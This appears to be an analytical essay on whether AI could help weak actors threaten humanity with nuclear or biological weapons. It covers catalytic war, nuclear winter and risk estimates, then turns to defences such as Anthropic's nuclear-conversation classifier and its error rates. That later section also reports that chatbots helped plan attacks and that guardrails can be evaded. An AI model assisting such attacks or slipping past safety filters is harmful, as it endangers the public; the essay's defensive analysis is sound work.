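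Lin considers an application less risky if people have time to review the output, can compare it with known facts and can carry on if the AI fails. Predicting which missile parts will wear out meets all three conditions, but guessing an enemy's intentions during a crisis meets hardly any of them, since people may not learn the truth until it is too late.

Faster analysis can help or hurt a leader, depending on how people use the time it saves. If an AI could resolve conflicting signals in one minute instead of the eight that officers need, the leader would have seven more minutes to think or telephone the other side. But if the armed forces used those minutes to launch sooner, the gain in safety would disappear, even though the AI had worked perfectly.

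### When clumsy attackers get competent help

Incompetence also protects us by making many attackers fail. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed Tokyo with a harmless strain of anthrax, and Hahn came to the attention of the police because he appeared to be stealing tyres. These cases might suggest that people foolish enough to attempt something catastrophic will usually lack the competence to complete it.

This has probably been true so far, but it depends on the same person making both kinds of mistake. An AI could correct the technical errors without correcting the bad judgement. Someone who wrongly believes he can control a dangerous organism may now fail to produce it. With a competent assistant, he might succeed and only then discover that he can't control it.

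An AI could also warn its users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people start projects that they wrongly think they can control. Without AI, one in 100 succeeds, causing ten disasters. With AI, one in five of those who carry on succeeds. If the AI's warnings persuade three quarters of the people to stop, the remaining 250 cause 50 disasters. The warnings would have to persuade 95% of the 1,000 to stop to bring the number back to ten.

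The objection is strongest for nuclear weapons, since technical advice doesn't supply fissile material. It is much weaker for germs and software, which can spread from a single careless release.

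## How one weak actor's attack could threaten humanity

Bunn and Roth (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describe a terrorist group setting off a crude 10-kiloton nuclear bomb in a delivery van. On a working day in Midtown Manhattan, the explosion might well kill half a million people, not counting later deaths from fallout. They think 10 kilotons is towards the high end of what terrorists could manage. They also cite an estimate that a nuclear attack on a city would cut world output by about 2% and push 30 million more people into extreme poverty.

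Half a million people is about 0.006% of humanity. It would take about 2,500 such attacks to kill the 15% of the world's population that Bostrom counts as devastation, and even then the survivors might recover. One bomb can therefore endanger civilization only if people's reactions to it do far more harm than the explosion.

### A bomb that starts someone else's war

A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018) traces the idea to the 1950s, when American strategists such as Herman Kahn feared that a small nuclear power, by which they meant China, might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and come out relatively stronger. The fear faded once it was clear that both superpowers could also destroy the culprit. It returned after the Cold War, partly because of terrorists,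 who have no cities to threaten in return.

In 2010 the strategic studies scholar Robert Ayson concluded, in a passage that Hayes quotes, that it was "just possible" that a nuclear terrorist attack "could precipitate a chain of events leading to a massive exchange" between nuclear-armed states.

Suppose the bomb explodes in the capital of a nuclear power during a military standoff with another. The surviving leaders don't know who is responsible, and they put their nuclear forces on alert in case a larger attack is coming. The rival government knows it is innocent, but it sees crews preparing missiles and can't be sure the other side believes it is innocent, so it puts its own forces on alert. Each step is a reasonable precaution, but each makes the other side's fears seem more justified. Hayes emphasizes this kind of guessing, in which every state acts partly on how it expects the others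 to interpret its actions.

The attacked country might also retaliate against a state that was not involved. After 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan, which had sheltered al-Qaeda, and then Iraq, which had played no part in the attacks. Bunn and Roth think that a country whose city center had been destroyed might attack any state it held partly responsible, and that some resulting conflicts could conceivably become nuclear.

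However, investigators usually find out who carried out a terrorist attack. Lieber and Press (2013) found in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that investigators had identified the attackers in 97% of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. They add that finding a sponsor would be easy, since few states sponsored terrorism and only one of them, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them.

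This is good evidence that a government would be foolish to hand terrorists a bomb, which is the question Lieber and Press set out to answer, but it is less reassuring about mistaken retaliation. A weak actor who built a bomb with AI's help might have no sponsor. Scientists might trace stolen material to the country that produced it, but that would not prove its government had given it away. The list of suspects may also be longer now, since Iran supports Hezbollah and Hamas and inspectors can't say where its highly enriched uranium is. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) cautions against relying heavily on such tracing to support retaliation, because its value as a deterrent is uncertain. Leaders with missiles on alert may also have to act long before the investigators finish.

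Some attackers would welcome being identified. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), by an expert committee advising the US government, judges the probability of nuclear terrorism to be low and expects near-certain retribution to deter some groups. But it warns that others, including Islamic State and American "accelerationists" (extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society), seek retaliation to start a wider war or fulfil apocalyptic beliefs.

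A group that wanted such a war might not need a bomb. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many people considered catalytic war unworkable, but argues that digital technology is making it a more accessible alternative to acquiring a nuclear weapon. If so, AI could help a weak actor start a war without fissile material, for example by forging evidence of an imminent attack. But a forgery doesn't destroy a city, and the people it is meant to fool can check it. In 1979, American warning screens showed a realistic false attack, and no war followed.

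Nobody knows how likely any of this is. Hayes reports that analysts put the risk of nuclear war at between 0.1% and 1% a year, but says these figures have no objective basis. He also expects some readers to find his argument far-fetched. A terrorist bomb would be most dangerous during a severe crisis between nuclear powers, and such crises are rare. If they filled one month in every five years, a bomb that went off at a random time would have a 1 in 60 chance of falling within one. The chance would be higher if a group were trying to start a war, because it would time its attack for a crisis.

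### More nuclear-armed states

If AI helped weak states build bombs, there would be more governments that could start a nuclear war. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs, and twelve would make 66. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because most pairs have no quarrel that could lead to war. It is better to ask how many nuclear-armed enemies each new state would have. Suppose that three new nuclear states each had one, and that each faced a 0.2% chance of nuclear war with it every year (an invented figure). The chance of at least one such war in fifty years would be:

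1 − (1 − 0.002)^150 ≈ 26%

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make governments more cautious. If he was right, some of the new weapons would prevent conventional wars, and the yearly risk might be well below 0.2%.

A new arsenal would also be small. Half a dozen bombs could ruin a neighbour's cities, but they would endanger humanity as a whole mainly if larger powers joined in on opposite sides. Hayes thinks a conflict becomes less predictable as more nuclear-armed states take part. Each new arsenal would also give thieves another place to steal from, which could remove the terrorists' greatest obstacle. Even the United States, a rich and experienced nuclear power, lost six nuclear weapons or components before 1968 that it has never recovered, according to the National Academies.

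### Fear, repression and repeated attacks

After a terrorist nuclear attack, Bunn and Roth expect the attackers, or somebody else, to claim that more bombs are hidden in other cities. Even if the terrorists had used their only bomb, people might flee those cities in numbers that the countryside could not feed or house. Boyd notes in *The Intangible Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* that analysts have traditionally focused on physical destruction, although the social and political effects of even a limited attack would last long afterwards.

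A government in this position might impose martial law and drop the usual limits on searches and surveillance, particularly since the material for the bomb would have fitted in a suitcase. Bunn and Roth also expect powerful states to demand that others surrender their nuclear material or let foreign troops guard it. They quote the foreign policy analyst Stephen Krasner's prediction that "conventional rules of sovereignty would be abandoned overnight".

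Repression would be an existential catastrophe only if it spread across the world and never ended. After the 11 September attacks, the US government used torture and mass surveillance, but it later banned the torture and restricted some of the surveillance. Liberties can return when attacks stop. A long series of attacks would give governments less reason to restore them, and could give anyone who already wanted a tyranny an excuse to impose one. AI surveillance could make an oppressive government much harder to remove.

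A weak actor would struggle to carry out a long series of nuclear attacks. Each bomb uses up fissile material that is very hard to replace, and governments everywhere would guard their stocks more closely after the first explosion. Political order could break down if hundreds of groups had bombs, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, but fissile material would have to be far easier to get than it is now.

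### Nuclear winter and famine

A large nuclear war could kill more people than any of these other outcomes, and most of the victims would die of hunger. Fires in bombed cities produce soot. If the soot rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can block sunlight for years. The resulting cold and darkness are known as nuclear winter.

In 2022, a team led by researchers at Rutgers University combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China and several American allies.

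| Weapons used on cities | Yield of each | Soot (million tonnes) | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
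| 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The world's production of calories from the main crops falls by 7% over the first five years in the smallest war, and by about 90% within three or four years in the largest. The estimates assume that countries stop trading food, that people eat half of the grain that livestock would otherwise get, and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to live on while everyone else starves.

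The death estimates depend heavily on these assumptions. If people ate all the crops now grown for animal feed, wasted no food at home and shared food equally around the world, there would be enough for everyone after any of the five regional wars. The billions of deaths in those rows would therefore result partly from how people behaved after the war. After the largest war, sharing could not make up for the lost harvests.

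One terrorist bomb could not cause a nuclear winter on its own. At the rate in the first row, each burning city contributes about 50,000 tonnes of soot. The same team reports that recent forest fires in Canada and Australia sent 6,000 to 20,000 tonnes of soot high into the stratosphere, and no famine followed.

### The dispute over soot

Everything in the table depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two groups that used the same climate model to study the same war, fought with a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs, and reached opposite conclusions. Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, found the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years and ozone losses of 20 to 50% over populated areas. Reisner and colleagues, from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory,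 found a small effect that lasted a few years.

The groups' figures for the amount of soot were similar, at 5 million tonnes for Mills and about 3.7 million for Reisner, but they differed over how high the fires would carry it. Mills's group placed the soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up, based on studies of the Hamburg firestorm of the Second World War and a large Canadian wildfire. Most of it soon rose into the stratosphere. Reisner's group simulated the fires directly. Most of their soot stayed below 9 kilometres, and rain removed 78% of that within two months. When Reisner's group put Mills's soot into their own climate simulation, they too got a much larger and longer cooling.

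The disagreement is about how cities burn. A firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single rising column, needs about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Reisner's group used a suburb of Atlanta as their target, and critics calculated that it had only 1.4 kilograms per square metre in the area the bomb would set alight. They also objected that the simulation lasted only 40 minutes, although the wartime firestorms burned for hours, and that it left out the moisture that helps smoke rise. Reisner's group argued that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, and that collapsed concrete buildings tend to smoulder. Nagasaki, unlike Hiroshima, did not have a firestorm, probably because of its hills.

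*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a 2020 Livermore weapons laboratory study by Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, tested the effect of different amounts of fuel. When the fires burned 10 kilograms per square metre, the soot soon washed out and had no effect on the global climate. When they burned 160 kilograms per square metre, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth for about four years, about half as long as the shortest earlier estimate. Both earlier results are therefore believable for different kinds of city, and the choice between them depends on facts about buildings that researchers could measure.

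In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (*Arms Control Today*), Ross (2025) points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have usually predicted severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have usually doubted it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgement. He may be right, but the Livermore study is a partial exception, since it found substantial cooling when there was enough fuel.

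The US Congress requested an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and that the greatest gaps are in knowledge of fires and human behaviour. It did no modelling of its own, did not say how many people any particular war would kill, and left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its remit. According to Ross, the published studies largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the world, but disagree about whether that much would get there. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

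The committee also suggested that future studies model more realistic wars, with 150 warheads in a regional war, 400 in a moderate exchange and 2,000 in a large one, and a mix of urban and other targets. The famine estimates above assume as many as 500 warheads on cities in a regional war and 4,400 in the largest, so they are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

### Mass death and extinction

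Even the worst of these famines would come nowhere near causing human extinction. The team estimates that roughly a billion people, out of a population of 6.7 billion, would still be alive two years after the largest war. Australia and New Zealand would fare much better than most countries, although many refugees would probably arrive there. Ozone loss would cause more deaths over a longer period. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia.

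For that to become an existential catastrophe, something else would have to kill the survivors or prevent them from ever rebuilding. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord used his judgement, rather than a formula, to estimate that nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a catastrophe within a century. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he reached the figure after reviewing the history of close calls, and the danger he had in mind was famine during a nuclear winter.

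Others have made similar guesses. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford answered an informal survey on the subject. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together experts on these dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome of nuclear war | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
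| Tournament experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% |

The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 was 6% among the tournament's experts and 1% among the superforecasters. Both groups therefore thought nuclear war accounted for only a small part of that risk.

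Some critics think all these figures are much too high. One has calculated that the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war is about six in a trillion, less than a millionth of what Ord's estimate implies. This is the geometric mean of two figures, one based on past wars and the other on the details of a nuclear war, that differ by a factor of almost 9,000. An ordinary average would still be tiny, but it would be 47 times higher, and this sensitivity to the method is a reason not to take the exact number seriously.

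These estimates cover nuclear war from any cause. The risk that a weak actor triggers a nuclear war is smaller, and probably much smaller.

### Weapons that spread by themselves

A biological attack could threaten humanity even if no government overreacted, because a pathogen can spread on its own. If each infected person infects two others, one case becomes more than a billion after thirty rounds of infection, provided that nothing slows the spread. A single successful attack could in principle do as much harm as thousands of nuclear bombs. 80,000 Hours ranks biological weapons above every other new destructive technology because pathogens can replicate, kill and spread, often before anyone notices.

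Many analysts think the argument that one weak actor could threaten humanity applies better to engineered pathogens than to nuclear weapons. For a nuclear bomb to pose that threat, the actor would first have to obtain scarce fissile material, an obstacle with no equal in biology, and powerful states would then have to make a series of disastrous mistakes.

Ord's estimates show the same difference. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports that he put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century, and the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. His figure for engineered pandemics is more than thirty times his estimate for nuclear war, but it too is a judgement, and it isn't limited to weak actors.

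Extinction by disease would still be difficult. People change their behaviour when they are afraid, some have natural resistance, and some live in places that an infection might never reach. A pandemic could kill billions and still leave enough survivors to rebuild. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a weak actor could use a germ to cause mass death than that such an actor could end humanity.

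AI might also help invent weapons that nobody has thought of yet. 80,000 Hours notes that only twelve years passed between the first idea of a nuclear weapon and the bombing of Hiroshima. It mentions atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects atom by atom, as one possible technology. It also cites Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from "unforeseen" dangers created by humans. There can hardly be direct evidence for this estimate, because it covers dangers that nobody has identified.

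Past fears of this kind proved unfounded. In 1942 scientists working on the atomic bomb considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later examined whether the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator, could produce something that would destroy the Earth, and found no basis for the fear. In both cases a few experts had to think of the danger and check it before anyone went ahead. A weak actor could threaten humanity with a new weapon only if, unlike the atomic bomb, it were also cheap and easy to make.

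### How much weight to give a small chance

Bunn and Roth call nuclear terrorism a low-probability event, but argue that the harm would be so immense that even a small chance justifies an intensive effort to prevent it. This is an appeal to expected value, which means multiplying each possible loss by its probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a terrorist bomb in the next decade, a 5% chance that such a bomb leads to a large nuclear war, and a 1% chance that such a war kills everyone. (All three figures are invented.)

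| Outcome | Chance in a decade | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb destroys the centre of a city | 1% | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| The bomb leads to a large nuclear war | 0.05% | 5 billion | 2.5 million |
| The war kills everyone | 0.0005% | 8.2 billion | 41,000 |

If AI doubled the chance of a terrorist bomb, every figure in the last column would double. Extinction adds little to the total because it is much less likely than a war that kills most people. But the table counts only people alive today. Ord argues in a *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018) that the future is so much longer than the present that protecting it may be one of the best ways to help. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the expected loss from it rises to about 5 million lives, twice that from the war.

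Counting future lives, however, can seem to justify almost any project. Suppose that the future could contain ten thousand trillion people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth ten million lives, more than saving a million people today for certain. Almost anyone can claim that their project reduces the risk by that much, because nobody can check. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed man asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward the next day. However much Pascal doubts him, the man can promise a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt.

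Speculation can also make a danger seem to disappear. The discussion under *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, an essay on an online forum, includes an argument that even human extinction would probably not be permanent. If another species as capable as ours takes 132 million years to evolve on average, and the Earth has a billion years left for it to happen, the chance that none ever does is:

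e^(−1,000/132) ≈ 0.05%

The arithmetic is correct, but the average comes from assumptions about evolution that nobody can test. Even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. Bunn and Roth can imagine a terrorist bomb either prompting a new push for disarmament or convincing governments that they need nuclear weapons more than ever.

Long chains also magnify errors. If each of the three invented probabilities could be ten times too high or too low, the chance of extinction could be anything from five in a billion to 0.5%. It is reasonable to trust a chain less when more of its links are guesses, and to ask whether a policy would still be worthwhile if the last few never happened. Better protection for fissile material would be. On the invented figures, a measure that halved the chance of a terrorist bomb would prevent 2,500 expected deaths from the explosion alone.

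## What could stop an AI-assisted attacker

To build a nuclear weapon with AI's help, an attacker has to get an AI to cooperate, obtain fissile material, and finish before anyone finds out. Defenders can try to stop him at each step, and laws can require companies and governments to try. AI safeguards are the first obstacle and have had much of the recent attention. For nuclear weapons, they are also the easiest obstacle to avoid, because an attacker can switch to a different AI but can't do without uranium or plutonium.

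### A filter for nuclear conversations

A company can't check answers on classified subjects by itself, so in April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude, Anthropic's AI, in a secure environment. Axios made the work public in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), a month after President Biden called on the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

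The NNSA used these tests to draw up a list of signs that distinguish talk about making weapons from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list in a form that secrecy rules allowed Anthropic to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA couldn't hand over classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' chats, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from examples the NNSA supplied, and the NNSA checked how the classifier sorted them. They then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

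In August 2025 Anthropic announced that, in preliminary tests, the filter had caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Anthropic was already running it on a share of Claude's live traffic, where it caught some of the company's own testers, who were sending deliberately suspicious questions and didn't know about the filter. It also flagged harmless conversations when events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons. Another program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as discussion of the news.

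*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. The dispute was not about the filter, but a safeguard that depends on a government's secret information can lose that government's help for unrelated reasons.

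### One real alert in 42,000

An accuracy of 96% sounds high, but hardly anyone who talks to an AI is trying to build a bomb. Suppose that one conversation in a million is dangerous, and that the filter is right 96% of the time about both dangerous and harmless conversations. In a million conversations it will probably flag the dangerous one, along with 4% of the others, which is about 40,000:

share of alerts that are real = 0.96 / (0.96 + 40,000) ≈ 1 in 42,000

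Nearly all the alerts are false unless false alarms are almost as rare as real cases. The same is true of software that searches for secret nuclear plants.

In the reported results, the filter missed 5.2% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, but was later corrected. A filter with that error would raise 52,000 false alarms for every million harmless conversations.

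How much the zero proves depends on how many harmless conversations were in the test. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 test prompts altogether. If the published rates come from about 300, we can work out the mixture. With *h* as the share of harmful prompts:

0.948 × h + 1 × (1 − h) = 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. A filter that wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless conversations has a (1 − f)^80 chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. For f = 3.7%, this chance is still 5%, so by the usual statistical standard, the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%.

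| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (with 96% detection) | 40,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 3.7% (the most the test allows) | 37,000 | 1 in 39,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | about 1 in 2 |
| None | 0 | all |

The last four rows use the reported detection rate of 94.8%. The test result is compatible with both the second row and the last, so we can learn very little from it about how useful an alert is. To show that false alarms are rarer than one in a million, Anthropic would need to test about three million harmless conversations without a single false alarm.

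The table overstates false alarms because most people ask an AI about things like code or cooking, which the filter is unlikely to mistake for weapons work. The harmless test prompts were probably harder to classify, since the filter had to distinguish weapons work from legitimate nuclear subjects. Suppose one conversation in a thousand touches on nuclear matters and false alarms occur only among those. Even at a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, there would then be 37 false alarms per million conversations. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, about one alert in 40 would be real, which investigators could handle. But one in a million may be far too high an estimate. If the true figure is one in a billion, only one alert in 39,000 would be real, as before.

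The filter's misses may matter less than they seem to, because a bomb project would need months of advice. If the filter had an independent 5.2% chance of missing each harmful conversation, someone who had three would go undetected only about once in 7,000 times. In practice the misses won't be independent, because a person whose way of asking gets past the filter once will probably get past it again. A careful attacker also may not sound much like the invented ones in the test.

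### Does Claude know anything worth filtering?

In Matthew Gault's 2025 WIRED report, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon. Will It Work?*, Heidy Khlaaf dismissed the project as "security theater." Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf argued that a model's knowledge is limited to what was in its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, its failure to reveal any doesn't show whether the NNSA asked the right questions. In Khlaaf's view, a filter based on such tests and on common nuclear knowledge is a poor safeguard. Khlaaf also saw no scientific basis for assuming that a model would develop nuclear abilities without further training. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists took the danger more seriously, but wanted Anthropic to explain its concerns in more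 detail. He also noted that secrecy means outsiders have to trust whoever decides what the filter looks for. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the filter, prepares for future risks.

Khlaaf is right that a model that reveals no secrets in tests may simply contain none. The claim about future models is less convincing, because Dobson and Selden also had no secret data, yet they designed a plausible bomb from public sources with much reasoning and some help with tests. AI has become much better at such reasoning since 2025. Building a filter before it is needed seems sensible, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the danger is under control.

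Khlaaf also worries about giving AI companies nuclear data at all. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) discuss proposals to use language models to write licensing documents for nuclear plants. This would give the companies sensitive design information, which the models might learn and later reveal. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the companies have no experience in classifying nuclear secrets or managing their misuse. The NNSA's arrangement with Anthropic largely avoids this problem because the agency shared a list of warning signs but not the secrets. But a filter designed by people who can't see the secrets may be worse at recognizing them.

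Guerra and Khlaaf also cite research suggesting that attackers can always find a way around a model's guardrails. *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reports that all four chatbots the office tested helped it plan conventional attacks. Safeguards that sometimes fail still slow an attacker down, and each failed attempt may draw attention to him, so they are more useful against a project that takes a year than against one that takes an afternoon.

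### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards like these don't work on a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't filter users' questions or close their accounts. Users can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

A filter on a company's own AI service mainly delays attackers. If open models reach the level of today's best closed ones in a year, the filter withholds that level of help for about a year. The delay has little value unless governments use it, for example to remove uranium from a badly guarded site.

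Developers of open models have to act before they publish. They can leave dangerous texts out of the training data. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes this method as promising but unproven. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models without texts on biological threats. These models were much harder than usual to retrain on the subject and did about as well on other tasks, but they could still use such information when a user supplied it. The method suits nuclear weapons less well because much of the relevant physics also applies to reactors, and a model that knew none of it would be no use to an engineer at a power station.

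Otherwise the only protection is for developers not to publish, and it fails if even one of them thinks the risk is acceptable and publishes, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

### Guarding the material

Guards around a plutonium store work just as well whether an attacker's AI is filtered or unfiltered. To use invented figures, suppose an AI safeguard stops 90% of the attackers who use AI companies' services, but half of all attackers use open models. The safeguard would then prevent only 45% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A security programme that halved every attacker's chance of getting fissile material would prevent 50%. With both in place, 27.5% of those attacks would still succeed.

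The Frontier Model Forum reached a similar conclusion after a series of workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. It suggests that, because material is the bottleneck, testing and strengthening the protection of nuclear sites may deserve more attention than the abilities of AI models. The Forum is an association of AI companies, which would rather have someone else pay for the precautions, but it is probably right about nuclear theft. The same reasoning would fail in biology, because there is no comparable store of rare material to guard.

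Nuclear sites rely on "defence in depth", meaning several independent barriers, so that a thief who gets past one still has to face the next. If a thief has a 10% chance of passing each of three barriers, he passes all three once in a thousand attempts:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If AI doubled the attacker's chance at each barrier, he would succeed eight times in a thousand. The experts at the workshops thought AI could help in roughly this way, by making existing kinds of attack easier to plan. Much of the information about civilian sites is public, which mattered less when someone had to request and read each document. AI can gather scattered documents and draw conclusions from them, so site managers may have to reconsider what they publish. An insider is a worse problem, because one trusted employee may be able to pass every barrier. If one attempt in fifty had such help, those attempts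 would account for more successes than all the others combined.

The barriers to an attack now include computer systems, and AI may be better than people at finding their weak points. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, cites an official who said the model found weaknesses in highly secure systems within hours, in a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. The official said this did not mean the model could have exploited them in that time. The systems' owners learned of the flaws before an attacker did. Nuclear sites could arrange similar tests, though poorer countries might need help.

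International law has improved somewhat since Bunn complained about the lack of binding rules. An amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 2016, requires its members to protect civilian material on their own territory. It does not cover military material, which includes most of the world's highly enriched uranium. The AI industry may also create more places that need guarding. Guerra and Khlaaf object to the US government's offer of weapons-grade plutonium to nuclear energy start-ups, including Oklo, which is backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

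Guarding nuclear material can do little to stop a state that makes its own. Other governments have to discover the programme and persuade or force the state to stop. The detection model described earlier suggests they should invest in finding such programmes before a scandal forces them to.

### Putting clues together

AI companies can see what an attacker asks their models, which gives them a view of his preparations that the police lack. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked several kinds of malicious use, including research that could have led to biological weapons. This shows that monitoring finds some people worth stopping, but it doesn't show how many it misses.

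A weak alert becomes much more useful when other evidence supports it. Suppose that one nuclear alert in 40 is real, so the odds are 39 to 1 that the person flagged is innocent. Investigators then learn that he has tried to buy something that real plotters are 100 times as likely to seek as innocent people are. The odds are now 100 to 39 that the plot is real, a probability of about 72%. The two clues together might justify a raid, though neither would on its own.

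Combining the two clues works only if they are independent and somebody can see both. A nuclear engineer may well ask about reactors and buy unusual equipment, so for him the second clue adds very little. A company that reports every suspicious conversation to the police will expose many more innocent people than plotters. A group that uses an open model leaves no conversations to inspect, so investigators have to rely on informants, purchases and attempts to get the material. Fortunately, buying equipment and getting the material are the parts of the project where AI replaces the fewest people.

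### From Asilomar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 8 and 9 April 2026, more than 100 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biology met at Asilomar in California, the site of the biologists' 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. In *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) write that they included the AI industry because companies usually learn of a new danger long before governments can respond. They add that companies have often been reluctant to restrict models that make money. Herzog and colleagues want a permanent forum where developers and outside experts decide together which AI abilities need limits.

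The organizers published seven principles that June. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) ask developers to assess new abilities before release and to support stronger oversight as the risks grow. They also want to protect the AI models that inspectors use, so that states can't learn from them how to avoid detection. They say restrictions on dangerous technology should be paired with efforts to reduce the reasons states and others have for wanting it, which is sensible given how many capable states have chosen not to build a bomb. Other principles call for human control over nuclear weapons and for defences against AI-made falsehoods.

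These aims are reasonable but not binding. The five organizers adopted the text on the basis of the discussions, so it isn't a promise by everyone who attended. Soon after the 1975 meeting, the main US funder of medical research made the biologists' advice a condition of its grants. No comparable body funds the leading AI companies, so the precedent is less encouraging than the choice of venue suggests.

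Governments have found it hard to agree even to mention AI-related nuclear risks. Herzog and colleagues report that the final draft of the outcome document for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference no longer included specific language on these risks. These conferences work by consensus, so a few objectors can get a passage deleted. Existing duties under the treaty still apply to a state that uses AI to build a bomb, but the treaty's members missed a chance to say how they would respond.

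### Laws and voluntary promises

Since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has required every state to outlaw attempts by private individuals and groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Such laws won't deter someone who expects to die in the attack, but they let the police arrest people who are still preparing.

It is less clear how the secrecy rules of the US Atomic Energy Act apply to an AI that works out a weapon design by itself. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an essay from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, considers whether AI models might conflict with the Act. The Act's penalties depend partly on what people knew and intended, and the essay notes that developers could hardly plead ignorance because they regularly discuss these risks in public. But the government has had trouble enforcing such secrecy before. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop the magazine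 *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere.

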